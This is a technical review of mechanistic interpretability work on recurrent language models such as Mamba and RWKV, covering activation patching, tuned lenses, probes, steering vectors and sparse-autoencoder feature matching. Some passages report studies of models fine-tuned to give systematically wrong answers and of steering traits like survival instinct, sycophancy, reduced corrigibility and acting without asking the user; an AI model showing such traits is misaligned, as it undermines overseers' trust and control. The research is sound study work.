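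The RWKV trace is weak evidence for that idea. It covers a single prompt, and the retrieval happens before the name is complete, perhaps because "Eiffel" already identifies the subject. It also restores whole layers, so it can't show which channels carry "Paris" forward. Peng and colleagues' plot of decays doesn't show this either, because it comes from a smaller model whose layers can't be matched one to one with those of the traced model.

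### Copying from earlier in the prompt

The fact that Jordan played basketball comes from the model's weights, whereas in a copying task the answer appears earlier in the prompt, so the model has to store it in memory and retrieve it later. The simplest case is induction, where the model should predict B after a sequence such as A B … A.

Wang and colleagues traced induction through Mamba-130m by path patching, a form of activation patching that lets a change spread only along chosen routes. Their corrupted prompts replaced B with another token. They first patched the memory of each layer just before the second A. In layer 17, this lowered B's score, which the model later converts into a probability, by 8.1 to 10.2, depending on the distance between the two As. Layer 20 had the next largest effect at short distances, with a drop of up to 2.0. Layer 12 had a similar effect when the As were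 64 or 128 tokens apart, but not at shorter distances.

Wang and colleagues then looked for when B enters layer 17's memory. Patching the output of the short convolution at B made no difference, but patching it one token later lowered the score by 9.1 to 16.8. The convolution's inputs at both A and B mattered, so the convolution combines information about the two tokens, and the model writes the combination to memory one token after B. In a transformer, one attention head typically brings information about A to the position of B, and a second head uses it when A occurs again. Mamba could also write to memory at B, where its convolution already covers both tokens, and they don't know why it writes one token later.

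*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a more language-like task on Mamba-370m, which has 48 layers. In the first sentence of a typical prompt, three friends named Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office. The second sentence begins "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to", and the correct next word is "Lucas", the only name not yet repeated. The model gets about 96% of these prompts right.

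Patching the input of each layer and token separately and setting each layer's output to zero both identified layers 0 and 39 as important. Either layer could matter because it moves information between tokens or transforms it within a token. To distinguish these roles, the researchers gave every layer's convolution values from a corrupted prompt, which removes the useful transfer between tokens. They then restored the layer that improved accuracy the most, and repeated this until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 was always restored first. Layer 15 also appeared in every final set, but layer 0 was missing from 82% of them, so layer 0 seems to work mainly within each token.

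In layer 39, the convolution shifts the names one token forward. Patching the part of the convolution that reads the previous token had a large effect at the token after a name. Wang and colleagues saw the same shift when they briefly tested this task on their own model.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also found that they could remove about half of the layers, one after another, with little loss of accuracy. They mention a privileged basis in the residual stream as one possible explanation. The result does suggest that distant layers use compatible directions. But rotating the stream and all the matrices that read from or write to it would produce a model with the same accuracy after the same removals, so the result gives no reason to favour single residual coordinates.

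In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch and examined how they copy. Each prompt lists key-value pairs and then repeats one key, as in "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", where the answer is 3. A key here is a token in the prompt, not a vector inside the model. The main test used 32 pairs. The researchers corrupted the relevant key and then restored the vector entering the second layer at one of three positions. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer, in percent, for the widest models, which have 256 residual coordinates.

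| | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 100.0 | 90.3 |
| Corrupted key | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Restored at the key | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Restored at the value | 100.0 | 5.4 |
| Restored at the repeated key | 4.3 | 90.3 |

In the transformer, the first layer moves the key's information to the value, where the second layer uses it. In Mamba, the first layer completes the recall by itself, since restoring the vector at the repeated key recovers all of the lost performance. Arora and colleagues patched inside that layer and found that the algorithm is more like the transformer's than this result suggests. In nine of the ten Mamba models with non-negligible performance, the layer's convolution had moved the key's information to the token after the value, which is the next key in the list. The one-token delay therefore occurs even in tiny models that were never trained on natural language.

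Mamba learned this task with a convolution that covered two tokens, but not with one that covered a single token or without one. On a second task, in which related tokens could be further apart, Mamba succeeded without a convolution and stored the association at the value, as a transformer does. So recurrence doesn't necessarily cause the delay. Mamba-3, whose recurrence can replace the short convolution, might not show it.

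The convolution would be a good place to look at single inner channels. Each channel has its own four weights, and a channel with the weights (0, 0, 1, 0), listed from the oldest token to the newest, would pass on the previous token's value. Inspecting the weights in layer 17 of Mamba-130m or layer 39 of Mamba-370m could show whether a few channels specialize in this one-token delay. The three studies patched the convolution's activations in all channels at once, so their results can't show this.

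### What whole-vector patching leaves open

Nearly all of these experiments identify layers, token positions and whole vectors. The number of values that each intervention replaced or cut shows how far this is from a single channel:

| Study | Model | Intervention | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sen Sharma and colleagues | Mamba-2.8b | residual vector in one layer | 2,560 coordinates |
| Sen Sharma and colleagues | Mamba-2.8b | recurrence outputs in ten layers | 51,200 channels |
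| Endy and colleagues | Mamba-2.8b | slow or fast third in nine layers | about 15,400 channels |
| Wang and colleagues | Mamba-130m | memory of one layer | 24,576 numbers |

Replacing all the coordinates of a vector has the same effect in the original coordinates as in rotated ones, so patching a whole vector can't provide evidence for channels over directions. The division into slow and fast channels does depend on the coordinates, but patching either group tests thousands of channels at once, and the groups are based on how long channels retain information, not on what information they hold.

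A finer test would copy only part of the vector. For a direction d of length 1, the patched activation would be

z_patched = z_corrupted + (d · (z_clean − z_corrupted)) d

which changes the component along d and leaves everything at right angles to it alone. If d has a 1 in one channel and zeros elsewhere, this patches that channel. Suppose the clean and corrupted vectors differ by (3, 4) in two channels, and the score of the answer depends on the component along (0.6, 0.8). Patching the first channel restores 36% of the difference in score and patching the second restores 64%. Patching along (0.6, 0.8) restores all of it.

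The direction has to come from prompts other than the pair being patched. Patching along the difference between that pair's activation vectors replaces the whole vector, so it would succeed even if the answer depended on only one channel. A fair comparison would choose the best direction and the best channels on one set of facts and test them by patching on another.

Among these studies, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's experiment on names in layer 39 comes closest to patching a direction. They modified the input to the recurrence using activations averaged over prompts, which made the model output a different name. They take this as evidence that the layer represents names linearly, with one representation for a name's first appearance and another for its second. An average over prompts can capture what a name's activations have in common across contexts, so this is better evidence for a direction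 than a patch from a single prompt. It doesn't establish how many inner channels the direction needs.

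## Whether the tuned lens, probes and steering transfer

Much interpretability work on transformers starts from directions rather than single channels. Researchers read a property from the residual stream with a learned map, or add a vector to the stream and observe how the output changes. Paulo and colleagues tested whether three such methods also work on Mamba and RWKV. All three use only the residual stream, which Mamba and RWKV also have, so the methods needed almost no adaptation. The researchers also tried a fourth method, adding a vector to the recurrent memory.

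They did not run every test on every model:

| Method | Mamba | RWKV | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned lens | 790m, 1.4b, 2.8b | version 4, 3b | Pythia |
| Probes on models that answer wrongly | 2.8b | none | BTLM-3b |
| Steering the residual stream | 2.8b | version 5, 7b | BTLM-3b, Llama-2-7b-chat |
| Steering the memory | 2.8b | version 5, 7b | none |

The last three rows use a Mamba trained on SlimPajama, a text collection also used to train the transformer BTLM-3b, so these two models give the cleanest comparison between architectures. The RWKV results come from two versions with quite different memories, and the study has no probe results for either.

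### The tuned lens

A model's final scores depend on the residual vector after layer ℓ plus everything that later layers add to it:

scores = W · Norm(z(t,ℓ) + o(t,ℓ+1) + … + o(t,L))

Here L is the number of layers, Norm is the final normalization, and W produces one score per possible next token. The logit lens simply leaves out the later updates:

LogitLens(z) = W · Norm(z)

This gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped at layer ℓ. The reading is poor if the middle layers hold the prediction along different directions from the ones W reads. The tuned lens corrects for this with a learned matrix and offset for each layer:

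TunedLens(z, ℓ) = LogitLens(A(ℓ) z + b(ℓ))

Training adjusts A(ℓ) and b(ℓ) so that the lens matches the model's final prediction, while the model itself stays fixed.

Paulo and colleagues trained these lenses on part of the Pile, the text collection used to train all the models in this test. The tuned lens had a lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth, as in transformers. So Mamba and RWKV-4 also seem to build up their predictions gradually.

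The logit lens worked much worse on Mamba's early layers than on RWKV-4's, but performed similarly on the two models' later layers. The researchers attribute this to Mamba's tied embeddings, which means that it uses the same table to turn tokens into vectors and to turn the final vector into scores. Before the first block, the residual vector for "like" is the table's row for "like". The lens scores each token by the dot product of its own row with this vector. A row usually has a large dot product with itself, so the lens predicts that "like" will follow "like".

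The tuned lens also did worse on Mamba than on RWKV-4 or Pythia at the same relative depth, and in an example from Mamba-130m it still repeated the input in the early layers. The researchers suggest the same cause, but the argument is weaker here because the matrix A(ℓ) could learn to turn the vector for "like" into one that favours a likely next word, and doing so would lower the training loss. Comparing Mamba with a version that has separate tables would show whether the explanation is right.

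A good tuned lens shows that a prediction can be read linearly from the whole residual vector, but not how many coordinates are needed to read it. For Mamba-2.8b, each matrix A(ℓ) has 2,560² weights, about 6.6 million, so every coordinate can affect every score. Restricting A(ℓ) to a diagonal matrix would test individual coordinates, because the lens could then only rescale each one. If this restricted lens worked well in the original coordinates but not after a random rotation of the residual stream, single coordinates would have a stable role across layers.

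### Probes on models trained to answer wrongly

For the probe experiments, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned models on eleven tasks, each with two possible answers, to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". They then trained linear probes on easy Alice questions and tested them on hard Bob questions, using the correct answers as labels. A successful probe must therefore generalize from easy to hard questions and from contexts where the model answers correctly to contexts where it makes mistakes.

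The simplest probe takes the difference in means,

w = mean of z when the label is true − mean of z when it is false

and scores each activation vector by w · z. The measure of success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe 1.

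The difference in means did best, averaging 0.78 for Mamba and 0.75 for BTLM. Five other methods averaged 0.71 to 0.76 for Mamba and 0.66 to 0.71 for BTLM. (The paper's summary gives BTLM 0.52 for one of them, logistic regression on pairs of opposite answers, but the paper's results for the eleven tasks average 0.71.) Two of the five use no labels. When the researchers trained these two on all the contexts together, one fell to 0.54 in both models, while the other stayed at 0.69 for Mamba and 0.66 for BTLM.

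The averages hide large differences between tasks. The table compares the difference-in-means probe with Mamba's own answers, which are apparently also scored against the correct labels.

| Task | Own answers, hard Alice | Own answers, hard Bob | Probe, hard Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Authors | 0.87 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| Addition | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Subtraction | 0.91 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
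| Modular arithmetic | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Squaring | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The best evidence comes from questions about authors, where Mamba's answers for Bob were mostly wrong but the probe still recovered most of the correct answers. The probe scored higher on sentiment, but this is weaker evidence because Mamba's own answers for Bob were still mostly right. In modular arithmetic, Mamba did little better than guessing even for Alice, so there may have been no correct answer for a probe to find. Squaring is a clearer failure, since Mamba often answered correctly for Alice. BTLM's probe was also near chance on both tasks, at 0.55 and 0.54, so the problem isn't specific to Mamba.

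The probes also served as an alarm for unusual behaviour. The researchers collected the probe's outputs from all layers into a list x for each question, and fitted a mean μ and covariance Σ to the lists from easy Alice questions. They then measured how far each new list lay from these:

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

This distance separated hard Bob questions from hard Alice ones with an average AUROC of 0.76 to 0.82 for Mamba, depending on the probe, and 0.81 to 0.85 for BTLM. With the difference-in-means probe, Mamba's AUROC ranged from 0.63 on capital cities to 0.97 on subtraction.

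These results show that Mamba has usable linear directions for correct answers, but not that single residual coordinates would fail. A probe of the whole vector can score the same whether the difference between true and false cases is in one coordinate or spread across many. If the average activations for true and false cases differ by one standard deviation in a single coordinate and not at all in the others, that coordinate alone has an AUROC of 0.76. If the averages instead differ by a tenth of a standard deviation in each of 100 coordinates with independent noise, each coordinate alone reaches only 0.53, barely better than guessing, but a probe that sums them also reaches 0.76.

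Paulo and colleagues did not report how well the best single coordinate performed, for comparison. Radford and colleagues did this for their sentiment unit and found that one channel did almost as well as all 4,096. Repeating the comparison for Mamba would take little work. The researcher would need to choose the coordinate on the easy Alice questions and test it only on the hard Bob ones.

### Steering with a difference in means

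Steering tests whether a direction affects the model's behaviour, which a probe alone can't show. Paulo and colleagues used contrastive activation addition, which computes a steering vector for each layer as

v(ℓ) = mean of z(ℓ) with the behaviour − mean of z(ℓ) with its opposite

The prompts were questions with two answers, A and B. One asked whether the model consented to a change that would make it use more slang. Each question appeared once with the answer that showed the behaviour and once with the other, and the researchers took the means at the position of the answer letter. To steer the model, they added m · v(ℓ), with a multiplier m usually between −3 and 3. The seven behaviours were coordination with other AIs, corrigibility (accepting correction), hallucination, myopic reward (a preference for immediate rewards), survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal.

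Both recurrent models responded to steering, most strongly in the middle layers. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was about 0.15 in Mamba-2.8b, for survival instinct, and about 0.2 in BTLM-3b, for hallucination. Several behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, barely changed in either model.

RWKV-5 7b responded less than Llama-2-7b-chat on some behaviours, again including these two. But its responses were steadier and more consistent across layers, while Llama's sometimes reversed as the multiplier grew. This comparison is weaker evidence about architecture than the one between Mamba and BTLM, because the researchers had fine-tuned RWKV, Mamba and BTLM on the same set of chats, whereas Llama-2-7b-chat came with its own chat training.

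For each multiplier, the study reports the effect at the layer where steering worked best. This exaggerates the effect, just as choosing channels by their measured effects exaggerates theirs. The study also has no control with random vectors of the same length. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the larger changes are probably real, because positive and negative multipliers moved the behaviour in opposite directions.

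As with the probes, the experiment does not show whether a single residual coordinate would have been enough. If later layers read a behaviour along a direction r of length 1, adding a vector v changes the reading by r · v. When r is spread evenly over Mamba-2.8b's 2,560 coordinates, each entry is about 0.02 in size, so a push on one coordinate must be about 51 times as long as a push along r to have the same effect. A push that large might well ruin the model's output. If r lies mostly in one coordinate, a push on that coordinate can be about the same length as a push along r.

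A researcher could distinguish these cases by keeping only the k largest entries of a steering vector, rescaling the result to the original norm, and measuring the effect for different values of k. RWKV would be more interesting to test than Mamba, because its token shift singles out individual coordinates of the residual stream, whereas Mamba's architecture hardly does.

### Steering the recurrent memory

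Recurrent models offer a second place to steer. Paulo and colleagues computed the same difference in means for the memory and added it there. This also changed the behaviour of both Mamba and RWKV-5. (It predates the edits to memory with learned atoms that Young presents as the first steering of this kind.)

Steering the memory and the residual stream together usually worked slightly better than steering either alone, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. The researchers suggest the two overlap, because a vector added to the residual stream also changes what the model writes to memory.

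The choice of measure may also contribute. Suppose a behaviour has a probability of 0.80 and each intervention multiplies its odds by about 1.65. One intervention raises the probability to 0.868, a gain of 0.068. Both together raise it to 0.916, a gain of 0.116, which is less than twice the gain from one even though neither intervention interferes with the other. This effect can't explain the result for survival instinct in Mamba, where adding the second intervention slightly reduced the response.

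The researchers also used memory steering to change free text from RWKV-5. They took the difference between the model's memory after "Use French." and after "Write in English." They added half of this difference once, just before the model replied to a request for a story about dogs, and the model told the story in French. Similar pairs of instructions produced a hostile lecture and a story in the style of a text message. These are selected examples, and each difference came from a single pair of prompts, so it could also reflect details of their wording.

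The French story is surprising because memory decays and the researchers added the vector only once. The rows of RWKV-5's memory matrix decay at different rates, so the added vector shrinks and changes direction. The rows that decay slowly may have kept enough of it for the model to continue in French. But the model also reads its own output, so an effect that lasted only for the first few words could have been enough. Erasing what remains of the vector after those words would distinguish the two explanations.

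The memory contains far more than a few behaviours. In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) froze a Mamba model and trained a second Mamba to reconstruct a text from the first one's final memory, including the last inputs to its short convolutions. For the 130-million-parameter model, the overlap between the original and the reconstruction was 98.6 out of 100 for texts of 4 tokens, 85.0 for 128 tokens and 66.6 for 256. Numbers were especially hard to recover. In news texts, the reconstructions left out 50.8% of them with the smallest model and 22.7% with a 1.4-billion-parameter model.

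This reconstruction requires only that a trained network can extract the numbers from the entire memory, which is a much weaker requirement than a linear direction for each fact. A number missing from the reconstruction might still be in memory, in a form that the second network hadn't learned to decode. The experiment did not test single channels or fixed directions.

Adding a fixed vector to memory also assumes that the result is a state the model can use. *DREAMSTATE* (2026) assumes that the valid states of RWKV-7 form a manifold, a possibly curved subset of all states. It proposes learning this subset with a diffusion model, which generates samples by gradually removing noise. If the assumption is right, adding a large multiple of the vector could move the state outside this subset, even if small multiples work.

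### A direction that predicts but does not steer

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) combines probes, dictionary features and steering in a larger model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B. Three of every four layers in this model use Gated DeltaNet, a recurrence related to those in Mamba and RWKV, and the fourth uses attention. Gated DeltaNet shrinks each head's memory by a single factor, as Mamba-2 does, and removes what is stored under the current key, much as RWKV-7 does.

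Yap built steering vectors for five traits, such as autonomy and eagerness to use tools, from pairs of prompts designed to bring out or suppress each trait. A sparse autoencoder turned the residual vectors into activations of dictionary features, and a linear probe learned a weight wᵢ for each feature i. The steering vector is the sum of the features' directions with these weights:

v = Σᵢ wᵢ dᵢ

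The test had 50 tasks in which the model could run code, search the web, read or write files, or ask the user for help. Without steering, it asked the user an average of 1.04 times per task and used other tools 0.30 times. With the autonomy vector at a multiplier of 2, it asked 0.12 times and used other tools 2.10 times. Use of other tools rose by 1.01 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.60 to 1.43. At a multiplier of 5, the model called no tools.

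Yap compared two vectors from the same layer and autoencoder, one for tool use and one for willingness to take risks. Their probes explained almost the same share of the variation in the labels, 79.2% and 79.5%, and the vectors were nearly at right angles. The tool-use vector increased the use of tools other than asking the user by 0.39 standard deviations, while the risk vector at best left it unchanged. Yap concludes that the risk direction predicts behaviour without causing it.

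These numbers are weak evidence of a direction that is predictive but not causal, although such directions can exist. With 50 tasks per condition, each effect has an uncertainty of about ±0.4, so 0.39 is barely distinguishable from zero. The paper also lists an effect of 0.26 for the risk vector at a multiplier of 2, on what appears to be the same measure. The tool-use vector had a clearer effect of about 0.62 at that multiplier, but their difference is within the uncertainty.

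Yap also concludes that all five vectors mainly change a single disposition to act rather than ask. This result comes partly from the measure of autonomy, which counts a run as autonomous whenever the model doesn't ask the user, even if the model does nothing. The vectors for risk and persistence had the largest effects on this measure, 1.29 standard deviations each, but both mostly suppressed tool calls without replacing them with other actions.

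The timing of the intervention also mattered. The autonomy vector had an effect of 0.61 when Yap added it only while the model read the prompt, but 0.02 when he added it only while the model generated its response. Yap infers that the model settles on a behaviour while reading and that the recurrent memory carries the decision forward. The data fit the first claim but don't establish the second, because the attention layers also let later tokens draw on the steered prompt directly. Keeping the steered memory while restoring the attention layers' unsteered records of the prompt would separate the two routes.

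The study doesn't compare its steering vectors with a simple difference in means, as Yap acknowledges, so it can't show that the autoencoder improved the steering. It also doesn't compare them with single residual coordinates. Of the 16,384 dictionary features, 48 account for half of the autonomy vector's squared weight. The method makes such concentration more likely, because the probe gives zero weight to any feature that was never active on its training prompts.

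Yap published the vectors, so anyone could repeat the count on the model's 2,048 residual coordinates. A random direction would have half its squared length in its largest 250 or so coordinates. A much smaller number for the autonomy vector would suggest that the trait lies partly along single coordinates. Steering with only those coordinates could then confirm this.

### Scaling coordinates one at a time

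Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, steered Mamba-130m by multiplying single coordinates of layer 20's activations by constants. They call these coordinates "activation subspaces", but the appendix identifies each by a single number from 0 to 767. That range matches the model's residual coordinates, not its inner channels, so the units are probably residual coordinates of the block's output. This is uncertain because the paper also places the intervention inside the recurrence.

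The researchers selected the units whose activations varied most across texts, then set them to zero one at a time and measured next-token accuracy on the Pile. They multiplied a unit's activation by 5 if zeroing it reduced accuracy by more than 2%, and by 2 if zeroing it changed accuracy by less than 2% in either direction. They tuned these factors on the Pile and used them unchanged on other benchmarks.

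The selection excluded few units, if any. According to the text, 668 units were selected and 590 of them were steered. But the appendix seems to list all 768, because its group with the largest effects contains 127 numbers, not the 27 given in the text. On either count, the intervention scaled more than three quarters of the coordinates.

Sunku Mohan and colleagues report an average improvement of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. They also report that the average over three long-context tasks rose from 72.6% to 78.3% for Mamba-130m and from 85.1% to 86.8% for Mamba-2.8b. Their control results are less favourable. The table gives accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, for different choices of units in layer 20.

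| Units scaled | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 72.5% |
| the selected units | 72.5% |
| random units | 67.0% |
| all units equally | 61.5% |
| units with low variance | 46.5% |
| units with high variance | 33.5% |

The chosen coordinates did less damage than the alternatives, so they are not interchangeable. But scaling them produced no gain over the unsteered model, even though the paper's text names IFEval as the benchmark with the biggest improvement, 17.5%. On LongBench v2, the researchers cut the long inputs to 256 tokens, and the unsteered 130-million-parameter model already scored 100%, so accuracy could not improve.

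The tuning results are erratic too. Accuracy on the Pile was 47.0% without steering, 43.0% with a factor of 1.5, 47.4% with 2, 46.0% with 3 and 48.5% with 5. A real effect would probably vary more smoothly with the factor, so the gain of 1.5 percentage points at the chosen factor of 5 may be noise.

The results of removing units are hard to reconcile. For most of the selected units, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy, but removing all the selected units together raised it from 63.5% to 78.0%. Interactions between the units could in principle explain this. The researchers interpret layer 20 as a bottleneck that concentrates too much information, which would allow both removal and amplification to help. Unstable measurements are another possible explanation, especially since the unsteered accuracy on the Pile is 63.5% in one test and 47.0% in another.

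Scaling each coordinate by its own factor depends on the choice of axes, so a version of this experiment could compare channels with directions. It would need a control that the pruning studies lack, in which randomly rotated directions are selected and scaled by the same procedure. Steering the few coordinates with the largest individual effects on their own would also help. If removing one coordinate of one block really lowers accuracy on new text by more than 10%, as the paper reports for the top group, that coordinate would be a good candidate for a meaningful single channel.

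## Comparing raw channels with sparse-autoencoder features

Probes and steering vectors test one direction at a time, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces thousands of directions at once, which researchers can compare with raw channels on the same test. Wang and colleagues came closest to doing this for Mamba. They tested whether a unit in a transformer has a counterpart in Mamba that is active on the same tokens.

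### Matching a transformer's features to Mamba's

They compared Mamba-130m with Pythia-160m, a transformer with the same tokenizer and training text. Both models have 768 residual coordinates, but Pythia has 12 layers and Mamba has 24. The researchers trained a separate SAE with 32 × 768 = 24,576 features on the residual stream after each layer of both models. They then ran both models on 1 million tokens of web text and recorded every feature's activation on every token.

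For feature i of Pythia, the similarity score is

ρ(i) = max over j of E[(pᵢ − p̄ᵢ)(mⱼ − m̄ⱼ)] / (σ(pᵢ) σ(mⱼ))

Here pᵢ is the Pythia feature's activation on a token, mⱼ is the activation of Mamba feature j, bars mark averages, σ is the standard deviation and E averages over all tokens. The fraction is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the two activations rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relation. The search for the best j covers all 24 layers of Mamba. Wang and colleagues call the result the maximum pairwise Pearson correlation.

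Suppose two features are either on or off, and each is on for 1,000 of the million tokens. Their correlation is then almost exactly the fraction of one feature's 1,000 tokens on which the other is also on, so a score of 0.74 would mean about 740 shared tokens.

To put the score for Mamba in context, the researchers repeated the search in a second Pythia trained with a different random seed (the number that sets a training run's random choices, such as the starting weights). They also repeated it with a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia.

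| Units in Pythia | Where the search looked for a match | Average best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | SAE features of Mamba | 0.74 |
| SAE features | SAE features of a second Pythia | 0.76 |
| SAE features | a second set of SAEs on the same Pythia | 0.81 |
| MLP neurons | Mamba's activations after SiLU | almost no matches; no average given |

The average is therefore only 0.02 lower when the architecture changes than when the seed changes. More than 60% of Pythia's features matched about equally well in Mamba and in the second Pythia. The true gap may be a little larger than 0.02, because Mamba's 24 layers had twice as many candidates as the second Pythia's 12. Much of the shortfall from 1 comes from the SAEs, since two sets trained on the same model reach only 0.81.

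The matches also follow depth, with a feature from layer l of Pythia usually having its best match near layer 2l of Mamba. Searching from Mamba to Pythia instead gave higher correlations, which the researchers attribute to Mamba's larger share of simple features. Mamba's first five layers mostly match Pythia's first two.

Wang and colleagues repeated nearly the same experiments on a 169-million-parameter RWKV version 4 model and reached nearly the same conclusions. The correlations were slightly lower than for Mamba, though the text gives no averages. They suggest that SAE training may explain the lower correlations, and they do not claim that Mamba is more like a transformer than RWKV is.

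### Why the raw units may have failed to match

Raw units matched far less well between models than SAE features did, but the two comparisons differ in more than the unit. The SAEs were trained on the residual stream, while the raw units came from inside the blocks. The raw comparison also pairs different kinds of components, because Mamba has no close equivalent of an MLP neuron. The paper does not specify whether its activations after SiLU came from the inner channels or from the gate. A cleaner test would train SAEs on the same activations used in the raw comparison, then match both the raw units and the SAE features between models.

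The number of candidates also differs. The SAE search covers 24 × 24,576 = 589,824 Mamba features. If the raw search used one activation for each of the 1,536 inner channels in a block, it had 36,864 candidates, one sixteenth as many. The highest correlation tends to be larger when there are more candidates, even if all the correlations are due to chance.

Chance can't explain a score of 0.74, however. With a million independent tokens and roughly normal activations, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.001. The largest of 590,000 such correlations would be about 0.005, and the largest of 37,000 about 0.004. Rare features can correlate more strongly by chance, but two features that are each on for ten tokens and share one have a correlation of only about 0.1.

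A larger set of candidates also helps by offering more close matches to choose from. Layers only add to the residual stream, so SAEs in neighbouring layers probably learn slightly different versions of many features, and the search picks the best one. Each inner channel belongs to a single block, so the search has no such versions to choose from. A useful control would replace each SAE's dictionary with 24,576 random directions in the same layer, with thresholds that make them active as rarely as the SAE's features. If the random directions matched much worse than the trained dictionaries, the size of the search would not explain the result.

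Superposition would also produce the low raw-channel correlations. If an inner channel's activation is the sum of k independent features of equal variance, its correlation with each of them is 1/√k, or 0.1 for 100 features. The near absence of matches is therefore expected if single channels are polysemantic, but also if they have clear meanings that the two models divide up differently.

### Matching and meaning

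Suppose one model has a channel for French text, and the other has five channels that divide French text into equally common, non-overlapping subjects, such as law and cooking. All six channels have a clear meaning. But the channel for French is active on five times as many tokens as each of the others, so its best correlation with any of them is only about 1/√5, or 0.45. A low correlation across models therefore doesn't show that a unit is hard to interpret within its own model.

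Two units can also have a high matching score without having a clear meaning. Both models receive the same tokens, so two units that respond to the word piece "ch" would match perfectly, even though the piece occurs in many unrelated words. More than 30% of Pythia's features had a correlation above 0.95 with a feature in Mamba, but Wang and colleagues found that features with scores close to 1 typically respond to individual tokens, such as a punctuation mark, a digit or a suffix. More complex features mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8. Two such features can share a theme but differ in which examples activate them most strongly.

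The researchers checked this pattern by having GPT-4o, a large language model, rate each feature's complexity and consistency from the ten passages that activated it most. Simpler features had better matches, and features with scores below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable, so the match score carries some information about meaning. But the ratings appear to cover only Pythia's dictionary features, not Mamba's features or the raw units of either model. They also leave out weak activations, so they can miss a unit's other roles.

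Wang and colleagues argue that subtracting the score for the second Pythia from the score for Mamba cancels the effect of complexity. The subtraction does isolate the effect of changing the architecture, but it can't show how much of the remaining 0.74 comes from what the models learned and how much from the shared input. An untrained Mamba would help separate the two, but the study had no such control. An untrained Mamba's residual stream already contains a different random vector for each token, so an SAE could find single-token features in it, and these might match Pythia's well.

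### A 99.98% match without a chance baseline

In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) conclude that 99.98% of the features in one middle layer of Mamba-130m align strongly with a feature in one middle layer of Pythia-70m. They compared the two layers on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia, training an SAE with 12,288 features for Mamba and using a public one with 32,768 features for Pythia.

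Their measure treats a feature as on whenever its activation is above zero. For a Mamba feature m and a Pythia feature p, the Jaccard similarity is

J(m,p) = (tokens on which both are on) / (tokens on which at least one is on)

Each Mamba feature's score is its highest J with any Pythia feature. The scores ranged from 0.2343 to 0.4116. The researchers called a feature aligned if its score was above 0.35, and 12,285 of the 12,288 features (99.98%) passed. They chose this threshold after looking at the range of scores, so the percentage mainly reflects where they set it.

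A Jaccard similarity of 0.35 is not an especially close match. Two features with that score that are on equally often share 52% of their active tokens. Even the best score in the study corresponds to only 58%. Wang and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.74, which for an on/off pair would correspond to a Jaccard similarity of about 0.59.

The scores also need a comparison with chance. Suppose two unrelated features are each on for a share p of tokens. Both are on for a share p², and at least one is on for 2p − p², so the expected similarity is

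p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

If both features are on for the same share p of tokens, the expected similarity reaches 0.35 when p is about 0.52. If their shares differ, at p and q, the expected similarity is pq / (p + q − pq), which grows with q and reaches p when q is 1. A Mamba feature that is on for 40% of tokens could therefore score nearly 0.40 just because Pythia has a feature that is almost always on.

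| Mamba feature on | Unrelated Pythia feature on | Expected Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% of tokens | 0.4% of tokens | 0.002 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.11 |
| 52% | 52% | 0.35 |
| 40% | 90% | 0.38 |

The value of this result therefore depends on how often the features are on, which Nagaraj and colleagues don't report. They also don't report how sparse their Mamba SAE was, or how many Mamba features share the same match in Pythia. If thousands of Mamba features matched one or two Pythia features that are nearly always on, the 99.98% would not be evidence of shared concepts.

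For typical sparse features, 0.35 would be far above chance. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) examined an SAE on the residual stream of GPT-2, an older transformer. The average rate was 0.18% for features that rarely reappeared across seeds and 0.44% for features that nearly always did.

The distribution of scores suggests that the Mamba dictionary was not of this kind. All of its features scored between 0.23 and 0.42. Some lower scores would be expected, because dictionaries often contain features that are rarely or never active, and some higher ones, because Wang and colleagues found many almost perfect matches for single-token features between the same Mamba model and a larger Pythia. Frequently active features would produce a narrow range of middling scores by chance, but an error in aligning or recording the activations might also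 produce one.

Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a null distribution and suggest comparing random pairs of features. A better baseline would shift one model's activations by several thousand tokens and repeat the whole search. This preserves how often each feature is on and, mostly, how long it stays on, but breaks any real connection between the models. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) used this type of control to test whether changes in a Mamba model's features signal a change in market conditions. The detector had a precision of 0.022, compared with an average of 0.021 over 1,000 shifted versions.

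The paper's claims about differences between the architectures are based on the three features that missed the threshold. One responds to the "External links" heading in Wikipedia articles and another to the separators in web addresses. The third responds to times in tables, slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and capital letters in foreign words. Its closest match in Pythia responds only to line breaks after times in tables. The researchers suggest that Mamba's fixed memory forces unrelated items into one feature.

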